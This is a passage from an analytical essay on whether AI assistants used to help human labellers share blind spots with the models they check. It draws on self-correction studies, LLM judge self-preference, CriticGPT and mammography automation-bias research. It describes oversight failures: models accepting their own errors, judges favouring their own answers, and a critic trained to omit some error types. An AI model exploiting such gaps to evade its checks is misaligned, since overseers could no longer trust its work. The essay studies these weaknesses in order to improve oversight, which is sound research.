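where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. If both models in the example put all their probability on the option they choose, o is 0.67, e is 0.507 and CAPA is 0.33. It would rise to 0.39 if all 15 shared errors matched and fall to 0.19 if only 5 did.

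CAPA also distinguishes near ties from firm disagreements. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost the same. However, CAPA combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, and its estimate of chance agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

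### What the argument needs instead

The argument about blind spots depends on the assistant's miss rate, a, which is the chance that it accepts an answer given that the trained model got it wrong. None of the three measures provides this rate. Suppose the assistant checks an answer by solving the question itself and accepting only a match, which is how Kim and colleagues set up their model judges. In the example, it would accept 12 of the trained model's 20 errors, or 60 per cent. If the two models swapped roles, the new assistant would accept 12 of 40 errors, or 30 per cent. Error consistency, agreement when both are wrong and CAPA would stay the same, because they do not depend on which model is checking the other.

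Even the 60 per cent depends on how the assistant checks. An assistant that helps a labeller usually reads the trained model's answer and looks for flaws. It may spot a flaw in an answer to a question it would have got wrong itself, or accept a well-argued wrong answer to a question it would have got right. A test in which both models only answer questions cannot detect either case.

A direct test would be to give the assisting model answers from the trained model that are known to be wrong and count how many it accepts. To test the second premise, the researchers would also have to count slips and blind-spot errors separately.

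### The same weights in a fresh context

A developer can have a copy of the trained model critique an answer in a fresh context, without the model's earlier reasoning. This may help if the error came from the partly random way models usually choose words, or from an early wrong step that the rest of the answer built on. It is less likely to help with a blind spot, such as the awkward sentence about the bridge.

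Starting the second check afresh can make the random part of the two checks independent for any given error. But some errors are still harder for the model to catch than others, so the variance term remains. Littlewood and colleagues prove that applying the same fault-finding method twice, separately, never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever faults differ in difficulty.

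Two copies of a model can be even more alike than two programmers from the same population. If a developer removed all randomness and gave both copies the same instructions and the same answer to check, the second check would repeat the first. In the example with miss rates of 20 and 95 per cent, the two checks together would then miss 57.5 per cent of the errors instead of 47.1 per cent, which is no better than one check alone.

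Instructions to act as a critic help most if they change which errors the model tends to miss. Suppose the first check has the usual miss rates of 20 per cent for slips and 95 per cent for blind-spot errors, and the critic's instructions reduce the second check's miss rate for slips to 5 per cent but leave its blind-spot rate at 95. The critic misses only 50 per cent of errors overall, but 45.6 per cent still get past both checks, hardly fewer than before. With a critic that missed 50 per cent of slips and 40 per cent of blind-spot errors, only 24 per cent would get past both, even though that critic is much worse at catching slips.

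### Two developers, one web

Models from two developers share no weights, but much of their training text may come from the same websites. Similarly, the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately at two universities but could use the same reference books. Knight and Leveson argued that two companies would also draw on the same sources. The students' programs did not fail independently, and there is no reason to assume that separately developed models would.

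Whether two such models count as independent also depends on which checkers they are compared with. Suppose a popular website gives the wrong dose for a drug, and 90 per cent of models trained on web text accept that dose as correct. Compared with other web-trained models, the two are independent draws facing a difficult item, and both miss the error with probability 0.81. Compared with a wider group that includes pharmacists, the two share a cause of failure. The probability is the same either way, but the second comparison shows that another web-trained model would add little, while a checker that relies on a different source could add a lot.

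Models from different companies may still share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Training on the same web text seems unlikely to produce such a close match by itself, so a developer who buys an assistant from another company may be getting a model more closely related to its own than it realises.

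## Errors a model cannot recognise in its own work

A model can summarise an article, wrongly date the reopening of the bridge to March, then check its summary and report no errors. This can happen for several reasons, some of which do little damage to assisted labels. If the model would have caught the same mistake in somebody else's summary, a copy of it acting as the assistant may well catch it too. But the copy will probably repeat the mistake if it came from misreading the article, and Premise 1 depends on errors of this kind.

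### Four causes of a missed error

The most obvious cause is *ignorance*, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge that would expose the error or has learned something false. A model that reads the awkward sentence as "March" on every attempt is ignorant in this sense, even when it has the article.

A model with *unused knowledge* would answer "May" if asked for the date, but doesn't apply that knowledge to text it has just produced. An *unstated flaw* measurably affects the model, for example by lowering the score it gives the summary, but the model's critique discusses something else. A model with a *wrong standard* has the facts but applies the wrong criterion. It might check only whether the summary covers the whole article and ignore the dates.

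| Cause | Sign that it is at work | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model repeats the error when it answers afresh, and accepts it in other people's text | A source, tool, person or other model with the missing knowledge |
| Unused knowledge | The model corrects the same error in someone else's text | A fresh context, a prompt to reconsider, or training on examples of correction |
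| Unstated flaw | The model's score or internal activity marks the answer as doubtful, but its critique omits the flaw | Showing the labeller the score, or training the model to state what lowers it |
| Wrong standard | The model catches the error once its instructions name the criterion | Criteria or tests that someone else has written |

These signs can mislead. A model may answer correctly the second time by luck. Telling a model to check the month corrects its standard but also shows it where the error is, so a model that then finds the error may have needed only the hint.

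### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to use knowledge they have to correct errors in their own output. In one condition, the error appears in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, a user's message contains the same question and wrong answer, and the model replies. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, it had the knowledge and did not use it.

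The test has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, and 1,313 school mathematics problems into whose solutions GPT-4.1 inserted errors. Another 448 harder problems come with errors that language models had really made. Tsui counts an error as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer, and defines

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn / share corrected in the user's turn)

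On the school problems, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2 per cent of the errors in the user's turn but 1.9 per cent of those in its own, a blind spot of 97 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5 per cent.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3 per cent. On the school problems, it raised the models' average accuracy from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent, close to the 88.1 per cent they reached when the error came from a user. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

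Tsui traces the gap to fine-tuning examples, most of which contain no words that signal a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Over 98 per cent of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, which suggests that it learned a habit rather than facts. Models trained to reason at length before answering showed little or no gap.

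Most of the errors that Tsui calls blind spots are slips, because the same model catches them when they appear in someone else's text. They are therefore not the kind of blind spot that premise 1 requires. An assistant normally receives the answer as someone else's text too, in a message in a fresh context. Ordinary assisted labelling thus already helps a model use knowledge it failed to apply to its own work, and the 64.5 per cent figure is little evidence of what an assistant would miss.

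### A mathematical account of the gap

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the gap from the way a model generates text. They follow a small disturbance in the model's internal state. At each step a matrix describes how the new state depends on the previous one, and the product of these matrices gives the total effect. The *spectral radius* of that product, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the product is applied repeatedly, a disturbance fades when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1.

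They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own error then never fades. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to restore correction if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, which lies between 0 and 1, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

But wherever the blind spot is supposed to occur, the right-hand side is zero or negative. Any word that has an effect would then remove the blind spot, so the formula cannot explain why "Wait" works better than "But" or "However", as Tsui found. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, and then reverses it without a sound reason. The theory treats a user's error as ordinary input and the model's own error as an internal disturbance, although a language model also reads its earlier words as input. These flaws remain even though Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions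 come within about 3 per cent of measured rates.

Tsui's own experiments give better evidence about the mechanism. Tsui identified a direction in the model's internal activity that separates its own turn from a user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B along that direction, towards its state when reading a user's text, raised its correction rate on the school problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the model in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

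### Errors the models had made themselves

Another experiment by Tsui is the most relevant to the argument about assisted labels. It tested three small models on errors they had made and left uncorrected. Each model received its own wrong answer in a user's message, much as an assistant would.

| Model | Task | Errors shown | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
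| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |

The models corrected about 74 of 988 errors, or 7.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, which had corrected 65 per cent of the errors inserted into school problems, corrected at most about a tenth of its own errors. Harder problems explain part of the difference, but the three models still corrected only 10.5 to 12.5 per cent after Tsui removed the olympiad-level questions from ProcessBench.

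Ignorance is only one possible explanation for the other 92.5 per cent of cases. A model may accept the wrong answer because it knows no better, but it may also notice that something is wrong and then reach a different wrong answer, which Tsui's count treats as a failure. Or it may have the knowledge and not use it even on a user's text. Only the corrected errors are clear cases of unused knowledge, so Tsui presents the 4.3 to 10.8 per cent as a lower bound on unused knowledge.

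A flag is useful to a labeller even if the assistant cannot supply the right answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measured flagging directly in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5 per cent right. When the team showed the model its answers and asked whether they were correct, it accepted 98 per cent of the right ones and 68 per cent of the wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a new one, but only about a third of these replacements were right. If Tsui's models behaved similarly, they flagged perhaps three times as many errors as they corrected, and still missed most of their errors.

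*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates ignorance from the other causes more directly. It had six small open models answer questions about scans and other medical images, then asked the same model in a fresh context whether each answer was correct. The models accepted 71 per cent of their wrong answers. They also answered the questions again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the new one contained the same error, or one compatible with it, 79 per cent of the time. Bias towards an earlier answer cannot explain this repetition, because the models could not see that answer.

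The models could still detect some of what they had missed. When an accepted answer differed from the model's second attempt, the team asked a fresh copy of the model only about the visual detail that separated the two. This overturned 23.9 per cent of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1 per cent of the right ones.

Jin and colleagues also gave each model wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A model that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own. This supports premise 2 in the simplest case, where the assistant is the trained model itself. The models tested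 had at most about eight billion parameters and the task was visual, so the figures may not carry over to a frontier model that checks text.

### Flaws that a model does not state

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure the gap between the flaws that affect a model's judgment and those it describes. They compared a model's ability to generate answers, tell good answers from poor ones, and write critiques. To put these abilities on one scale, they sampled two answers to the same question from the same model.

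The quality of a random answer measures the generator, and the quality of the answer the model scores higher measures the discriminator. To test the critic, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how valid and severe each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is selected. If selection by score picks better answers than selection by critique, the score reflects problems that the critiques do not convey.

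Selection by score did better on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the difference stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, although larger models became better at criticising their own summaries. They improved even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15 per cent of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30 per cent of the strongest models' summaries.

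Saunders and colleagues point out that the score might respond to the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be weak, rather than to an unstated flaw, in which case the model has no particular flaw to report. People also supplied the reference judgments for summaries, so a flaw that nobody noticed could not show up in any of the three measurements. The models had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the improvement with scale would persist after such training.

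Kumaran and colleagues looked for unstated knowledge inside Gemma 3. A simple classifier, using the model's internal activity just after an answer, could predict which wrong answers the model would go on to reject, and did so much better than the model's stated confidence. The classifier predicts the model's verdict, so its success doesn't show that the model detects the errors it goes on to accept.

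When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the classifier gave some indication, from the model's internal activity, of whether the new answer would be right. It ranked a successful revision above a failed one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gemma's stated confidence did no better than chance. Gemma also changed 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had just accepted, and roughly a third of those changes were right, so it could produce the correct answer for nearly one in ten of the errors it had endorsed. A labeller who saw only Gemma's "yes" would not have known this, but seeing a second answer as well might have made them suspicious.

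### When checking is easier than producing

One objection to premise 1 is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Solving an equation may take many steps, but checking a solution only requires substituting it back into the equation. If this were true of most tasks, ignorance would explain few of the errors a model misses in its own work.

In many puzzles, checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the logic puzzle that Saunders and colleagues used, the model must make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Finding such an assignment can require a long search, but one unsatisfied clause proves an answer wrong.

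*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are generally better at checking answers to mathematics problems than at solving them. The solver gives one answer, while the verifier generates several, discards those the model scores poorly and keeps the one the model is least uncertain about. But the paper measures capability mainly by the model's own uncertainty. Choosing the least uncertain answer lowers the measured uncertainty even if the scores are unrelated to correctness, and a model may be very certain of a blind-spot error. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

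A checker has less of an advantage over the solver in harder mathematics, because following a long proof takes much of the understanding needed to write it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could check individual steps of answers to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own answers. All three models caught errors most easily in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

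The reply is weakest for factual recall, because a model checking who wrote a song needs the same fact it needed to answer. Still, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent when it reviewed its answers and tried again. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to a person who can't recall a name but recognises that a suggested one is wrong. Gemma was also better at spotting wrong answers supplied by the team than its own. We would expect this if the model didn't know the fact, because its own wrong answer is the one it found most plausible.

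Even a mechanical check depends on someone choosing the right thing to test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs written by AI agents for finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures behave under load. In 55 per cent of the cases, the agent's own checks fell short both in the choice of test cases and in the criteria for judging the results. Tests that were merely too lenient to detect a numerical error accounted for only 4.4 per cent. Some agents never tested relevant shapes or types of load. Running the same tests more carefully would not have helped these agents, but an engineer's list of required cases might have.

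*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a tendency for models to check only the most prominent condition of a scientific claim before accepting it, and suggests that models may accept their own wrong answers for the same reason. In assisted labelling, such a model would give a confident verdict on a whole claim after checking only part of it.

### What remains after a model checks itself

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that solve computing tasks by typing commands, so they can run programs and see the results. The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5 per cent of the time. They detected 61.4 per cent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4 per cent of those they detected.

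Self-checking of this kind raises the proportion of undetected errors among those left for an assistant. On these averages, an agent checking 1,000 wrong solutions would miss 386 and detect 614, of which it would repair 303. The 386 it missed would then make up 55 per cent of the 697 solutions still wrong, up from 39 per cent of the original 1,000. If the agent repaired every error it detected, only the ones it missed would be left for the assistant.

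The same selection occurs in the invented batch of 100 slips and 100 blind-spot errors, where the assistant flags 80 per cent of the slips and 5 per cent of the blind-spot errors, or 85 of the 200. If the trained model first checks its own work at the same rates and repairs whatever it flags, 20 slips and 95 blind-spot errors remain for the assistant to check. If the assistant's check is independent of the first within each kind of error, it flags 16 slips and about 5 blind-spot errors. Its catch rate falls from 42.5 to 18 per cent, although the assistant has not changed. If the assistant would flag only the errors that the trained model has already repaired, it flags nothing.

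A developer who tests an assistant on planted errors, or on answers from an older model that didn't check itself, will overestimate how many errors it will catch in the work of a model that does. This matters for Tsui's reasoning models, which should leave fewer slips in the work they hand over because they fix errors in their own text about as readily as in a user's. The small gap between the two rates doesn't measure the errors they would fail to fix in either place.

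Self-checking still lowers the total number of errors, as an assistant's help does, even though it raises the share that are blind spots. An error that survives one check may be caught by the next. The average detection rate that Luo and colleagues report doesn't show whether the same errors escape every time, as blind spots would.

Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, judged its answer and used the judgment to revise it. Depending on the data set, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and still accepted at the end, and the models corrected fewer than 6 per cent.

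Training can help a model recognise some errors it would otherwise miss. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that explicit practice in checking made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions and those of other models. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model attempt a task and a stronger one check and repair the attempt, then trained the smaller model on the successful repairs. Its success rate rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the version. Part of the gain may come from knowledge the smaller model learned from the stronger one. The developer of a frontier model may have no stronger model for it to learn from.

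### Why judges favour their own work

Researchers have also found that models acting as judges often rate their own answers above those of other models, a tendency known as *self-preference*. This could come from a shared blind spot or from something about authorship. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists several proposed causes. A judge may recognise its own text, prefer a familiar style, or have absorbed preferences from the data used in its later training.

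Earlier experiments often counted a vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. On questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

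In one test of general helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5 per cent of the vote, and 22.9 points of that remained after the control comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, the figure fell from 33.5 per cent to −7.6, so it slightly preferred the other models' wrong answers. Across nine data sets and 16 models, the control removed 89.6 per cent of the measured effect on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

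Other recent studies disagree about how much self-preference remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference for unlabelled work after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness. Labelling a text as the judge's own or someone else's changed its score, regardless of who had written it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) did find self-preference when judges marked answers against a list of criteria. On programming tasks, it persisted among texts that the judge found equally predictable, so familiarity cannot be the whole cause, and it was stronger when the judge recognised its own output.

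The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer can reduce the effects of labels and recognisable style by hiding who wrote an answer or having another model rephrase it. But the control used by Roytburg and colleagues shows that judges also vote for other models' wrong answers on questions they themselves got wrong. Much of the apparent self-preference therefore comes from judges being unreliable on the questions they fail. When a developer uses such a judge as an assistant, it will mislead the labeller about the trained model's errors on those questions, even if it cannot identify which model made them.

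## What labellers catch when the assistant says nothing

When the assistant misses an error, only the labeller can still keep it out of the training data. The example of the 200 flawed answers used invented rates for how often she catches such errors. To measure the real rate, researchers have to separate the errors the assistant flagged from those it missed, then compare what people catch in each group with and without help. The best-known experiments on assisted labelling report only totals, so much of the evidence on premise 3 comes from older research on breast X-rays and sentence grammar.

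### Eight critiques beside a summary

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Labellers in the assisted group also saw up to eight critiques from a model, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. Some summaries came from the same model that wrote the critiques. People wrote the others, either honestly or with a deliberately hidden flaw.

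With the model's help, labellers produced about 50 per cent more criticisms and took hardly any longer. They found something to criticise in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 per cent without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. So the model could help people find flaws in its own work that they had missed.

The assisted labellers seem to have written fewer critiques of their own, though. They adopted about as many from the model as unaided labellers wrote in total. Since the overall number rose by only half, they must have written about half as many themselves. They may still have looked just as carefully, because a labeller who would have noticed a flaw anyway may click on the model's version of it instead of writing their own.

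The catch rates given earlier, 45 per cent with help and 27 per cent without, don't show whether labellers still caught flaws that the model's critiques missed. If the critiques covered a quarter of the planted flaws, labellers who accepted those critiques and still caught 27 per cent of the rest would reach 45 per cent. If the critiques covered 45 per cent of the flaws, labellers who accepted them and caught nothing by themselves would reach the same total. The people who planted the flaws wrote down what they were, and Saunders and colleagues published both the flaws and the critiques that labellers saw, so other researchers could work out which case is closer to the truth.

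Even that would not answer the question about blind spots, because people invented the planted flaws. The only record of flaws in the model's own summaries is what the labellers wrote down, so nobody counted the flaws that both the labellers and the model overlooked.

### Bugs that people planted and bugs that people found

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran a similar experiment at OpenAI with computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from the same partly trained model as the version of ChatGPT they compared it with, so it was closely related to the models whose code it reviewed. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only in a folder called "safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that the function checked only the beginning of the file's path, so a folder with a similar name would also have passed.

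The experiment used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and were asked to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The second set came from answers that a labeller had already marked down for a clear fault. For these answers, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons.

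Neither set is a good place to look for blind spots that people and models share, because people wrote the inserted bugs, and the natural bugs, though made by models, were each included because a person had noticed them. The natural set therefore leaves out every error that labellers miss.

McAleese and colleagues also gave some contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they covered no more of the serious problems but contained fewer false criticisms. The contractors therefore helped by removing false criticisms, but found little that CriticGPT had missed.

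This fits premise 3, with two reservations. CriticGPT may have left little to add on these bugs. Also, contractors from the same pool judged how complete each review was, so a bug they all overlooked could not lower any review's score.

In another test, the critic examined answers that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it found a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeller rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 per cent of the time. The critic clearly caught errors that people miss, but the 24 per cent covers only the answers it objected to and does not measure errors in the others.

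An experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to what premise 3 needs, because automatic tests, rather than a person, determined which code was correct. Contractors saw two model-written solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed the tests, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference, and McAleese and colleagues report that the critics could not spot the bugs.

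They suspect that the critic had too little computing power, since they sampled many solutions to find correct ones but only one critique of each. The critic may instead have shared the misconceptions behind the failed solutions, which would produce the same result, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the contractors did not make up for what the critic missed.

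Training can also teach a critic not to report certain errors. McAleese and colleagues found that the version of CriticGPT trained only by reinforcement learning learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer who trains an assistant on faults that people think of may therefore give it a new blind spot for other faults.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

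Research on mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer, has a big advantage over these experiments because a biopsy or later screening shows whether a patient had cancer, even if everyone who looked at the images missed it. Since the late 1990s, some radiologists have used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the images. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2002), Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi treat the radiologist and the software as a single system whose reliability depends partly on how different the two are. Strigini also worked on the theory of diverse software described earlier.

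Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested how the software's failures affect readers' decisions. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged them without. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly asked for further tests.

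| Cancers | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the software caught fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. If the software had simply failed to help, the two figures in the last row would be about the same. The result supports the stronger version of premise 3, that people catch fewer of the unflagged errors than they would alone.

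The evidence is limited because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random. They planned the second group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results. Readers with the software also did worse on correctly marked cancers. That difference could have been due to chance, but it suggests that part of the gap may come from differences between the readers. Six cancers were probably impossible to see on the images. Excluding them leaves only five unmarked cancers, for which the figures were 33 per cent with the software and 54 per cent without it.

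Many readers also failed to notice how often the software was wrong. It missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30 per cent in an earlier trial with the same readers. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. If the trained model's remaining errors shift towards those the assistant misses, a labeller may likewise fail to notice that the assistant is catching a smaller share of them.

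Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a mark could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may stop searching early and never see the abnormality, or may see it, feel unsure, and take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. In assisted labelling, a labeller misled in the first way would never compare the date of the bridge's reopening with the article. In the second case, she would notice the discrepancy but decide that she must have misread the article.

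Both reactions are reasonable. The software marked about two areas per case on average, most of them harmless, so the absence of a mark was often more informative than a mark. The same holds for a good assistant. If 1,000 answers include the 200 flawed ones from the earlier example, and the assistant makes no false criticisms, 20 per cent of all the answers are flawed but only 12.6 per cent of the unflagged ones are. A labeller with limited time therefore has good reason to spend less of it on the unflagged answers. But most of the errors in those answers come from the blind spot.

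Other mammography studies found smaller effects or none. Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reported on a study in which doctors identified 37.4 per cent of unmarked cancers without the software and 30.1 per cent with it. For marked cancers, the figures were 82.7 and 83.1 per cent. *Current Available Computer-Aided Detection Catches Cancer but Requires a Human Operator* describes an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which observers found significantly more of the targets that the software had marked, with no significant difference for the others. That result supports only the weaker version of premise 3, in which people neither make up for the software's misses nor become worse at catching them.

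Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, avoided the problem of comparing different readers by reanalysing the earlier trial, in which the same 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software. The trial had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis found two opposite effects. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. Those six had been better than the others at finding the harder cancers without the software, catching about 40 per cent of them compared with 29 per cent.

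Six readers are very few, and Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers and cases into groups only after seeing where the effects were. They also identified the best readers by their scores without the software, so some of these readers would probably have scored lower on another reading anyway. They think this had little influence on the results. But when they separated the cancers the software had marked correctly from the others, they no longer found a significant effect on these six readers. The study is good evidence that help can affect people differently, but it doesn't establish that missing marks caused the loss.

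### When the help is a finished label

When an assistant proposes a complete label, it shows the labeller its errors instead of saying nothing about them. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied this situation in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, with people who annotate the grammar of sentences. For each word, an annotator records its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun and the object of "need". Programs called parsers can do the same, and many projects have people correct a parser's output instead of having them annotate from scratch.

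Five trained annotators worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one annotated it from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, without knowing where it came from. The fifth compared the three finished versions, also without knowing their sources.

The first parser's output matched the version annotators made from scratch on 82.3 per cent of words, counting both the dependency and the relation. It matched the version annotators made by correcting the parser's output on 89.2 per cent. Annotators who started from the parser's output therefore accepted many analyses that those working from scratch did not choose. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting value *anchoring*.

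Some of these differences may be harmless, because a sentence can have more than one defensible analysis. But the fifth annotator preferred the from-scratch version in 57 to 64 per cent of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. Where the corrector had accepted an analysis that the other parser did not produce, that share rose to between 74 and 85 per cent. Correctors had let through errors that annotators with the same training did not make when they started from scratch.

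Where both parsers gave the same analysis, the preference for the human version fell to between 52 and 58 per cent. This may be because the parsers were usually right when they agreed. These sentences may also have been as hard for people as for the programs, in which case starting from scratch would not have helped much.

Raters in the experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, described earlier, also did worse when they saw a language model's wrong answers. Because those experiments used language models, they are closer to assisted labelling than the mammography studies, but the mammography studies are a better test of an assistant that raises no objection.

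The earlier formula for surviving errors shows how much an assistant must flag to make up for a less careful labeller. Help reduces the number of missed errors only if

(1 − f)(1 − c₁) < 1 − c₀

where f is again the share that the assistant flags, and c₁ and c₀ are the shares of the unflagged errors that she catches with and without help. This assumes that she accepts every valid flag and that, working alone, she would catch flagged and unflagged errors equally often. With the rates that Patient Care reported, f has to exceed about 10 per cent. With those of Alberdi and colleagues, it has to exceed about 32 per cent. If labellers reacted like either group of readers, an assistant that flagged only 5 per cent of blind-spot errors would leave more of them in the labels than no assistant at all.

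### What a weaker judge can add

A labeller can improve on the assistant's judgments even if she is less accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition models classify the same distorted photographs separately, then combined their answers statistically. The combination could do better than people alone or models alone, even when one side was less accurate. But the gap in accuracy had to stay within a limit that depended on how strongly the people's confidence was correlated with the models'.

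A simplified calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose that the assistant and the labeller each form an impression of how suspicious an answer looks. Let d be the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound answers, in standard deviations, so that a better judge has a larger d. If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread and the assistant is the better judge, counting the labeller's suspicion as further evidence of an error improves on the assistant alone only if

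ρ < d(labeller) / d(assistant)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two impressions within each kind of answer, flawed or sound. Suppose half the answers are flawed, and d is 2 for the assistant and 1 for the labeller. The assistant alone is then right 84.1 per cent of the time and the labeller alone 69.1 per cent. If ρ is zero, the best combination of their impressions is right 86.8 per cent of the time. This falls to 84.7 per cent when ρ is 0.3, and to 84.1 per cent, the same as the assistant alone, when ρ is 0.5.

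The mammography data suggest that people and software can have difficulty with much the same cases. In the trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed, the 44 less skilled readers caught 90 per cent of the easier cancers and 29 per cent of the harder ones without help. The software correctly marked 82 per cent and 27 per cent. Readers could add little on the harder cancers, which the software missed most often.

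Steyvers and colleagues combined judgments that people and models had made separately. In assisted labelling, though, the labeller usually sees the assistant's output before she decides. If the lack of a flag makes her less suspicious, her impression moves towards the assistant's, so their judgments become more correlated and she can add less.

### Time for the harder errors

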